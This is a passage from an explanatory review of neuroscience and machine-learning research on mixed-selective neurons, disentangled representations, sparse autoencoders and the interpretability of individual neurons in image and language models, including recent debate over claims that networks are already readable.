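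Ruff and colleagues describe this as a causal link between format and function. The successful prediction supports their claim, but the experiment changed the activity of the two areas, not their formats. MT and prefrontal cortex also differ in their connections, so something other than format could explain part of the contrast. The task mattered too, since stimulating MT occasionally produced all-or-nothing choices when every direction was rewarded equally.

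### Why the studies disagree

Experimenters can detect mixing only among the variables they change. A neuron that responds to both colour and expected reward will seem to respond only to colour if the reward never varies. Correlated variables can also make neurons harder to sort, as in the juice task. Earlier studies differed in species and brain region, so Posani and colleagues compared many regions in one species and one task. That makes the comparison fairer, but the conclusion may not extend to other tasks or to primates. The macaque face patches, for instance, lie far beyond primary visual cortex.

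Researchers also differ in how they select neurons. Posani's colleague Liam Paninski points out in The Transmitter that researchers using a single electrode can easily miss quiet cells that respond to a range of things. Modern probes record many neighbouring neurons at once, but analysts still discard some of the data. Onken and colleagues kept only responses that varied strongly between types of trial, and Posani and colleagues kept only neurons whose firing their model predicted well enough.

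The statistical tests also differ. As one control, Onken and colleagues shuffled the neurons' responses separately for each type of trial, which removed both the groups and the correlations between trial types. A single elongated cloud could therefore pass this control but fail the stricter one that Posani and colleagues used. Onken and colleagues also found groups using a second test, which had detected none in the parietal cortex of rodents.

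The results conflict even in mice. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex while mice compared two tones separated by a delay. In both areas, the distribution of the neurons' profiles differed from a single bell-shaped cloud, and a clustering method found four groups in the prefrontal cortex and three in the parietal cortex. One prefrontal group distinguished the tones most strongly while they played, and another during the delays.

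The memory task may bring out groups that a simple visual decision does not. Osako and colleagues also included the timing of responses in each profile, though Posani and colleagues saw the same overall trend when they added timing. A cloud can also differ from a bell curve without containing separate groups, and a clustering program may then split it into several. At least two of the parietal groups encoded both the tones and the mouse's later response, so here too a group did not correspond to a single variable.

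### Separate directions in a mixed population

A population of neurons can keep variables separable even if every neuron mixes them. If one neuron's firing rate follows colour plus shape and another's follows colour minus shape, a linear readout can recover both variables, as it can with the rotated size and position.

Such a population can't solve the exclusive-or problem, since both neurons are linear. Adding a nonlinear part makes that possible but can interfere with generalization. Suppose the population's activity has three perpendicular directions. Along the first, it is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Along the second, it is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Along the third, it is $+\varepsilon$ for a red square or a blue circle and $-\varepsilon$ for the other two pictures. We can rotate these directions so that each neuron responds to a different blend of all three, without changing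 the distances between the pictures' activity patterns.

Now train a readout to tell red from blue using only squares, and test it on circles. The plane that best divides the two squares is perpendicular to $(1, 0, \varepsilon)$. The table shows how far the pictures lie from it on the correct side, and how far they lie from the best plane for the exclusive-or rule:

| $\varepsilon$ | Colour, squares | Colour, circles | Exclusive-or |
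|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.00 |

With no nonlinear part, a colour readout trained on squares transfers perfectly to circles, but a readout cannot learn the exclusive-or rule. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the four pictures are all equally far apart, so a readout can learn any rule, but a colour readout trained on squares is useless for circles. At intermediate values of $\varepsilon$, the colour readout transfers and a readout can learn the exclusive-or rule, but both tolerate less noise.

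In 2020, Bernardi and colleagues found this kind of compromise in monkeys. Each picture in their task called for a certain action and led to a reward or no reward. The rules occasionally switched without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of a hidden variable, the current context. The researchers trained readouts on some conditions, tested them on others, and called a variable abstract if its readout still worked on the conditions left out of training. Populations in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus encoded several variables in abstract form at once, but linear readouts could also learn many other divisions of the conditions. The arrangement of the activity patterns changed with task events and the monkeys' performance.

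Variables can also keep their directions when the task changes. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) found in *Building Compositional Tasks with Shared Neural Subspaces* that when monkeys switched between related tasks, their neural activity represented the relevant information along the same sets of directions. Someone who has learned to read a variable in one task might therefore be able to read it in another.

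A brain doesn't have to align these directions with single neurons. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped produce the mouse recordings, argues in The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to build because its wiring needs less precision. Other constraints, such as energy use, might favour separate neurons for each variable.

### What a linear readout can and can't tell a reader

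Mixed units are a smaller obstacle to reading a brain-like model than they first appear. The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* reports that, in the mouse recordings, variables that are hard to decode from an individual neuron can be decoded from a population. Similarly, a weighted sum of a model's units could recover "the object is moving left" even if no single unit has that meaning. However, finding the weights usually takes labelled examples, as it does with rotated factors.

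Being able to decode a variable is also weak evidence that the system treats it as a unit. If linear readouts can learn over 90% of all divisions of 16 conditions, most of the divisions they can learn are arbitrary, such as a group of eight conditions chosen at random. Testing the readout on conditions left out of its training is more informative, because there is no reason to expect a readout for an arbitrary division to succeed on them. This test can also detect a format like the one in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, where a readout for motion trained under one reward condition could give wrong answers under another.

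A readout can transfer and still be mislabelled. In Osako and colleagues' recordings from mouse prefrontal cortex, a readout trained to identify the first tone during the first delay could also predict, during the second delay, whether the mouse would lick. Someone who saw only the first delay would have labelled the direction "high or low tone". A better label might be "whatever the mouse is holding in memory", which changes within a single trial.

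## When low activity and positive firing rates separate variables

Saving energy is one reason a brain might give each variable its own neurons. A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes per second, and every spike uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, a code with separate variables uses the least energy given these two constraints. A designer can impose both constraints on an artificial network without using labels.

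### Two neurons and two variables

Suppose two neurons represent $x$ and $y$, which are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In the separate code, one neuron follows $x$ and the other follows $y$. Each needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from falling below zero, so the rates are $x+1$ and $y+1$. If we measure energy use by the average squared rate, each neuron uses its variance plus the square of its baseline, which is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, so the two together use 8/3.

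In the code rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons follow $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. Their variances are still 1/3, but each can fall to $-\sqrt{2}$, as the first does when $x$ and $y$ are both −1. Each neuron therefore needs a baseline of $\sqrt{2}$, and the mean squared firing rates of the two neurons add up to 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3. If negative rates were possible, neither code would need a baseline and the total would be 2/3 for both.

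The result changes if extreme values of $x$ and $y$ never occur together. If the pairs evenly fill only the diamond $|x|+|y| \le 1$, the separate code still needs baselines of 1, because $x$ and $y$ can each reach −1. The rotated variables never fall below $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so their baselines can be smaller. All the variances are now 1/6.

| Pairs fill | Cost of separate code | Cost of rotated code |
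|---|---|---|
| the square | 8/3 | 14/3 |
| the diamond | 7/3 | 4/3 |

### The general proof and its correction

Whittington and colleagues' first theorem extends the case of the square to any number of neurons and independent factors. Each factor has mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. Each neuron's rate $z_j$ is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline, and $M_{jk}$ is its weight for factor $k$. The total variance of the rates must equal a constant $C$, because otherwise activity would be lowest with every rate at zero.

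Since the factors are independent, they can all take their worst values at once, so neuron $j$ needs a baseline of $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$. The total cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right) C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|.$$

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no neuron has weights for two different factors, so the codes with the lowest total are the ones that keep the factors separate. For the rotated code on the square, the second term is 2, which is the difference between 14/3 and 8/3.

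In the second theorem, the network receives linear mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct these mixtures from its neurons' firing rates. The total size of the read-out weights is fixed, so the network can't save energy by shrinking its activity and enlarging the weights. The factors must also change the inputs in perpendicular directions and with equal strength. Again, each neuron in the codes that use the least energy follows at most one factor.

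Whittington and colleagues corrected this theorem in October 2026. The published version did not require the rates to be linear functions of the factors, and without that requirement the result is false. Their counterexample uses four neurons. One fires at rate $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ when that value is positive and is silent otherwise, and a second does the same for $-(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$. The other two encode $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$ in the same way. None of them needs a baseline, so the code's energy is only 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with equally large read-out weights. Yet every neuron mixes $x$ and $y$. Splitting $x$ and $y$ themselves into positive and negative parts also gives an energy of 2/3, so minimising energy no longer determines which of the two sets of axes the network uses.

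Many artificial networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and can produce such neurons. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, found that an efficient code splits dense variables this way, as the retina does, but not sparse ones, which are rarely active. For linear codes, the paper also covers factors whose effects on the inputs overlap. The penalty on weights then favours overlapping codes, which can mix variables that would otherwise separate and, in some cases, separate variables that would otherwise mix.

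### Which extreme values occur together

The diamond shows that the shape of the data can decide between the two codes. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when this happens for a linear network that reproduces its variables from positive rates and pays for both activity and weights. Let $\bar{s}_j$ be variable $j$ minus its mean, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The cheapest code is separate if and only if every possible mixture, with weights $w$, satisfies

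$$\left(\min_i \sum_j w_j \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar{s}_j \bar{s}_k \rangle > \sum_j \left(w_j \min_i \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\right)^2.$$

Here $i$ indexes the data points, and the angle brackets denote averages over them. The first term is the squared baseline of a neuron that mixes the variables, and the second accounts for correlations. The right side is the sum of the squared baselines of separate neurons. For the 45-degree mixture of $x$ and $y$, the left side is 2 on the square and 1/2 on the diamond, while the right side is 1 on both.

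Equivalently, the variables separate if the outline of the data encloses an ellipse defined by the lowest values and the correlations. In the two-neuron example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square encloses this circle, but the diamond lies inside the circle. If we cut equal triangles off the four corners of the square, the separate code stays optimal until we have removed about 17% of the area.

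Correlation alone therefore doesn't cause mixing, since even strongly correlated variables separate if every combination of their extreme values occurs. Simon and colleagues' theorem about perpendicular effects also required all combinations of values, but here intermediate values can be missing. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' tests, removing a single critical data point switched the best code from separate to mixed.

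Variables with bell-curve distributions are a borderline case. In a large sample of two independent ones, the most extreme points lie about equally far out in every direction, so a code that rotates the variables needs about the same baselines as one that keeps them separate. Positivity and low energy then barely favor the original variables, and would not determine the rotation that LeJEPA leaves open.

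The condition also assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives rare events an unrealistic influence. Dorrell and colleagues tested data that took only four values, the corners of a square, with one corner making up 1% of the sample. The network separated the variables when reconstruction errors carried a heavy penalty, but with a lighter penalty it reconstructed the rare corner less accurately and mixed the variables.

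### The "what and where" task

To test whether the rule holds for nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on 9-by-9-pixel pictures, each divided into nine regions and containing one lit pixel. The network had to report which region contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. It had 25 neurons between input and output, and training penalized their activity and the network's weights.

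When all 81 combinations occurred, the neurons divided into one group for "what" and another for "where". Without the constraints, the network still encoded both variables, but individual neurons responded to both. The results were similar when letter-like shapes replaced the single pixel.

The researchers then changed the training data in three ways:

- They removed combinations from one corner of the 9 by 9 table of "what" and "where" values. Removing one combination was not enough to mix the variables, but removing more produced mixed neurons.
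- They removed combinations along the diagonals, from the middle outwards. The neurons stayed separate even when the gap reached the four corners, because it took only one combination from each.
- They duplicated combinations along a diagonal, which made the variables correlated but kept every combination. This caused less mixing than cutting a corner, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong.

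These results support the range rule beyond the linear case. The experiment shows when single neurons encode more than one of the variables specified by the task. But it doesn't show that the constraints can discover variables, because the training targets were the "what" and "where" values themselves.

The same problem can arise in a network that makes predictions over time. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, to produce two waves. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves eventually passed through every combination of values, and the networks represented them with separate neurons. When one wave was exactly twice as fast as the other, some combinations never occurred (for example, $\cos(2t)$ is always 1 when $\cos(t)$ is −1), and the networks mixed the waves.

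### Discovering factors without labels

Whittington and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could discover six hidden factors while learning to reproduce 50 numbers computed from them. The autoencoders separated the factors only when positive activity, low activity and small weights were all required. This held for linear and nonlinear mixtures of the factors, though the theorem covers only linear ones.

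Making activity sparse did not have the same effect as making it positive. In separate tests on networks with training targets, a penalty on the sum of absolute activities didn't separate independent factors. The two-neuron example suggests why. If rates could be negative and the penalty were their average absolute value, the penalty on the square would be 1 for the separate code and about 0.94 for the rotated code, so it would favour the code that mixes the variables.

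For images, Whittington and colleagues used a VAE whose latent variables had positive means, and penalized the weights in part of the decoder. On 3DShapes, this model generally had a higher mutual information gap than any beta-VAE they tested, and it reconstructed the images well. Adding a ReLU to the beta-VAE also improved its score. However, a VAE's diagonal posterior already favours particular axes, so these results show only what the constraints add to that bias.

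Dorrell and colleagues tested the range rule on Isaac3D, a set of realistic synthetic images with known factors. Their autoencoder had heavily penalized weights and 12 latent variables, each limited to ten values. Again, removing corner combinations of factors from the data reduced separation more than removing central combinations or adding correlations did. This supports the range rule, but it is weaker evidence for positivity because the ten-value limit replaced the biological constraints.

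### Position and reward in the entorhinal cortex

The entorhinal cortex helps animals navigate. Its grid cells fire at regularly spaced places, and its object-vector cells fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object. Whittington and colleagues trained a model to predict its location, any objects there and the best next move. When objects changed places between rooms, the model developed two groups of units that resembled these cell types. Without the requirement that firing rates be positive, it developed one group with irregular responses. When objects always stayed in the same places, the grid-like units' firing locations shifted towards the objects.

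Real grid cells have shown both kinds of behaviour. In 2019, Boccara and colleagues found that grid cells' firing patterns warped towards rewarded places, so the cells mixed position with reward. The same year, Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the pattern but the cells still encoded only position.

Whittington and colleagues explained the difference by whether position and reward were independent. Dorrell and colleagues point out that position and reward were dependent in both experiments, because some places were more likely to be rewarded. But Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, which ruled out some combinations of position and reward. Butler's team also included periods with rewards in random places, so every combination could occur. In Dorrell and colleagues' simulations, units mixed the two variables only when every room had fixed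 reward locations. Their explanation fits both findings, but they developed it after the experiments and say it still needs testing.

### What the theory predicts about mixed neurons

If the theory is right, some mixed selectivity comes from the animal's experience and not from a need for flexible readout. Neurons may become mixed because an experimenter never presents certain combinations of variables, and widening the range of combinations should separate the variables into different neurons. Other neurons may only appear mixed. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects with correlated positions. Each unit encoded one object, but the units for the third object would seem to respond to both of the others if an observer didn't know the third existed.

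The range rule doesn't easily explain the results of Posani and colleagues' survey of mouse cortex. In the survey's task, the image appeared on both sides in every kind of block, so the rule alone would favour separate neurons for side and block. Yet most of the regions tested had no distinct groups of neurons. Whittington and colleagues suggest that an overtrained animal with few types of trial may simply recognize each type. Their theory predicts separate neurons for separate categories, and a neuron for one type of trial would look mixed when trials are described by side and block.

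### Positivity as an architectural prior

These constraints are easy to add. ReLUs and penalties on large weights are already common, so a designer may need to add only a penalty on activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) provides independent evidence that positivity helps to align functions with single units. The researchers trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that share no computations. Their index is high if silencing one group of units harms only the first task and silencing another group harms only the second. The index was 0.59 for networks whose units were always positive and 0.00 for networks whose units could be negative. After the best rotation, the networks with negative values reached 0.37, so they also partly separated the tasks, but not along single units. The two activation functions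 also differ in shape, so positivity may not explain the whole difference.

The theorems assume at least as many neurons as variables, which may not hold for a large world model. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that positivity and energy limits make both brains and artificial networks easier to interpret. They call their broader thesis, that a few biological details largely determine how brains compute, "a long way from substantiated", and say that vision needs much more work.

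The dependence on experience is a practical problem for anyone who wants to read the variables. If a self-driving car always slows down in fog, the most efficient code for its world model may mix speed and visibility in the same units. If the car later drives fast in fog, the most efficient code may separate them, and labels for the old units would no longer apply. A designer could add the missing combinations in simulation, but they would have to be common enough, or errors on them penalized heavily enough, to affect what the network learns.

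## Reading variables in networks that were not built to separate them

A penalty on activity shapes a network's variables during training. The alternative is to train an ordinary network on its task, with nothing added to separate its variables, and look for readable units afterwards. The first obstacle is that many neurons seem polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

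### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as the presence of a car.

Suppose two neurons have to store three features. They can use directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for "car", (−0.5, 0.87) for "dog" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "tree". A picture with only a car sets the neurons to (1, 0). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies this activity by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. It gets 1 for "car" and −0.5 for both "dog" and "tree". A ReLU then sets the negative values to 0, so all three readings are exactly right.

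If a car and a dog appear together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each feature is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are rarely active at the same time. It also works better with more neurons, because a space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions. Someone who looks at one neuron at a time, however, sees only mixtures of features.

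A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions without labels. It takes the activity $h$ of one layer, computes a much longer list of latent variables $z$, and reconstructs the activity from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the latent variables nonnegative and sets most of them to zero. Training minimizes $\|h-\hat h\|^2$, usually with either a penalty on total activity or a rule, called TopK, that keeps only the $k$ largest latent variables. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature.

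This is the same problem as disentanglement, but with a network's activity instead of pictures. Many sets of directions can reconstruct the activity, so, as in the 2019 impossibility theorem, selecting one set requires an inductive bias, which here is sparsity. If we turn the three directions by 60 degrees, they can reproduce (1, 0) only as the sum of (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). That takes two active latent variables instead of one and doubles the penalty, so training tends toward the original directions. Whether sparsity is enough to determine thousands of directions in a real network is an empirical question.

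### Whether two runs find the same features

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose tested whether there is only one such list. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of two runs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

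In the small language model Pythia 160M, two runs with about 33,000 latent variables shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 latent variables shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features appeared in none of the other eight. The threshold for a match is also lenient. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so an equal mixture of two perpendicular features would just count as a match for either.

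Some of the unshared features were easy to read. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the second run was almost unrelated, so a person with only the second autoencoder would not have known the first one existed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latent variables. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the match had to hold only in the decoder, and the model and autoencoder size were different. Some types of autoencoder were more consistent than others:

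| Type | Active variables per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most consistent type also reconstructs the activity least accurately. Longer training helps only up to a point. The share of unstable TopK features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

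The unstable features are numerous, but they matter less than the stable ones. They fire less often and tend to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation or word fragments. Switching off stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues trace some of the instability to the familiar problem of rotation. In an artificial test with 32 dimensions, they created 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run. They also found the plane, but divided it differently each time, so a feature in it reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The unstable features of GPT-2 likewise lie in a smaller region that different runs consistently recover. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises from rotation.

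Paulo and Belrose also found that larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. They note that several more specific features in a large autoencoder may replace one feature in a small one. Leask and colleagues, whose 2025 work both papers discuss, argue for this reason that these features are not basic units of the network. The number of latent variables can affect how finely features are divided, just as the number of slots can affect whether a car and its wheels are represented as one object or several.

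A good description doesn't show that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score well, although few of the features reappeared across seeds. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

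### Consistent and correct are different properties

Two runs that find the same variables could both be wrong in the same way. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines two properties. A model is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained run gives the same representation, apart from a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the true factors behind the data. The experiments with seeds test only statistical identifiability.

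Both definitions allow a small error $\epsilon$. If $f$ and $f'$ are the encoders from two runs, statistical identifiability requires some transformation $h$ in the allowed class for which

$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \leq \epsilon.$$

Their first theorem covers networks whose final outputs are the same on every run. It says that the representation in an earlier layer is then also the same, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

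$$\epsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $1+L$ limits how much the later layers can locally stretch or shrink distances, and $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L$ is 0 and so is the error. But the bound shrinks slowly. When $L$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the square root falls only from 0.46 to 0.14.

The second theorem shows that applying linear independent component analysis to the trained representation can resolve the remaining rotation. If the analysis converges properly, only the order and signs of the variables remain undetermined, and a small error stays small. Neither theorem requires the variables to match anything in the world.

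For that, the third theorem adds assumptions about the data. The true factors must be independent and must not follow bell curves, the process that turns them into observations must roughly preserve distances, and the network must reconstruct the observations perfectly. In one example, which again uses a white square, moving the square one step to the right always changes the same number of pixels, so distances between positions correspond to distances between pictures. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, but the distortion stays within limits as long as size and position do.

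Nelson and colleagues tested consistency by comparing pairs of networks trained independently on the same data. For two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, the average distance between matched representations was 0.382 of their overall spread when the axes could only be reordered or flipped in sign. The best rotation, which requires comparing the two networks on the same inputs, lowered the distance to 0.206. Independent component analysis, applied to each network separately, lowered it to 0.312, or 40% of the improvement from the best rotation. For masked autoencoders, it achieved nearly 60%. Ordinary networks therefore have somewhat reproducible axes, but independent component analysis only partly recovers them.

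They tested correctness on four sets of images with known factors. They trained a plain autoencoder, with nothing in its objective to separate factors, and applied independent component analysis afterwards. These are the average scores, where 1 is best:

| Method | One factor per variable | Information kept | One variable per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with biological constraints | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
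| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Plain autoencoder, then analysis | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Whittington and colleagues developed the autoencoder with biological constraints. Separating the variables after training worked about as well as building the separation into the objective, though it spread each factor over several variables more often than the beta-VAE did. On photographs of a real robot arm, a variant of the beta-VAE did better on the first score, 0.51 against 0.44. Nelson and colleagues also used the true factors to choose the settings, so these are best-case results. Someone without labels would still need a way to pick a good run.

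The method also helped on real data. OpenPhenom is a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope pictures of cells, and its representation mixes biology with laboratory effects, such as which plate the cells were on. Nelson and colleagues trained decision trees on this representation to detect whether a particular gene was disabled, then tested them on new plates. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.690 after rescaling the representation, 0.705 after independent component analysis and 0.679 after a random rotation (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The gain is small but appeared for all six genes tested. Since a rotation preserves all the information, the difference must come from the choice of axes, though nobody has shown that those axes correspond to variables we can name.

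### Repairing an old image network

All these methods assume that the network's own neurons are the wrong units to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped popularize the idea of superposition, rejected that assumption in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the evidence from InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons.

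Cammarata blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on faults in the architecture that made them "overflow", and on weak tools that made them look worse. Designers have since changed network architectures to help deep layers learn. When he applied these ordinary improvements without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons "easily interpretable". Better tools can't fully explain this result, because the late layers were still messy when he retrained the original architecture.

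He gives no scoring rule with this figure, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. The repaired network is online, so other people can inspect its neurons. How strong the comparison is depends on whether the same standard was used before and after the repair, and on whether people who didn't expect clean neurons would agree with the labels.

If the result holds up, architecture can make a network much more readable even when no part of the objective rewards separate variables. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to design a readable world model. But the designers were trying to improve learning, and readability was a side effect that their next improvement may not have.

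The readable neurons are also not factors in the earlier sense. A car neuron is easy to name, but "car" is not independent of "wheel" or "road", and the neuron carries little information about the car's size or position. The boundaries of the category also depend on how many neurons the network has. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small ones, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons cover specific kinds.

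Even the neuron for cats and cars may have responded to a single feature. Cammarata now thinks that feature was a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. As with mixed selectivity in the cortex, a neuron can look mixed because the observer has the wrong list of variables. But an inventive observer can find something in common between almost any two things, so finding a shared feature doesn't show that the neuron responds to it.

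### Neurons in language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. They estimate that about 90% of these half-neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. The two results can't be compared directly because the models, tools and criteria have changed.

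Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% depends on definitions. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. During training, another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, and Cammarata considers this kind of growth much less worrying than arbitrary packing, but a label based on the first stage would have become outdated.

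In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A person might therefore be able to ignore most of what the neurons do at any moment.

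AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Given a description, a second model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
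- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests because it requires a description accurate enough to stand in for the neuron. Detection against random text is much easier, since the description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also responds to Utah. Features from a random GPT-2 could also score well on this kind of test.

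A stricter control is to run the same analysis on random combinations of many neurons, to check whether the individual neurons' axes are special. Higgins and colleagues did this with face neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines when analysing what neurons do. They conclude that most neurons have a single or dominant role, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

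### Replies from outside Goodfire

Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The first reactions from other researchers were mixed. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's report, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

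*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result more directly by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which leaves a person about twenty times as many to read.

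Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched the shared expert, a block of neurons that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that block, it found that the same model needs 12% of its active neurons instead of about 8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by kind. It is unknown whether this is true of Goodfire's model, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neuron halves have one main function.

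It is also unclear whether the descriptions still work on unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that safety researchers care most about what a model does in unexpected situations, and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The descriptions could fail on such inputs, much as a readout trained under one reward condition could fail under another.

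In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information between layers, because the need for compression is greatest there. She doesn't expect them to overlap in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, researchers who think features overlap and those who think they don't could each be correct about different parts of the same network.

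In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output for both. A correct label for that effect would show which word the model is likely to produce, but not which John the model has represented.
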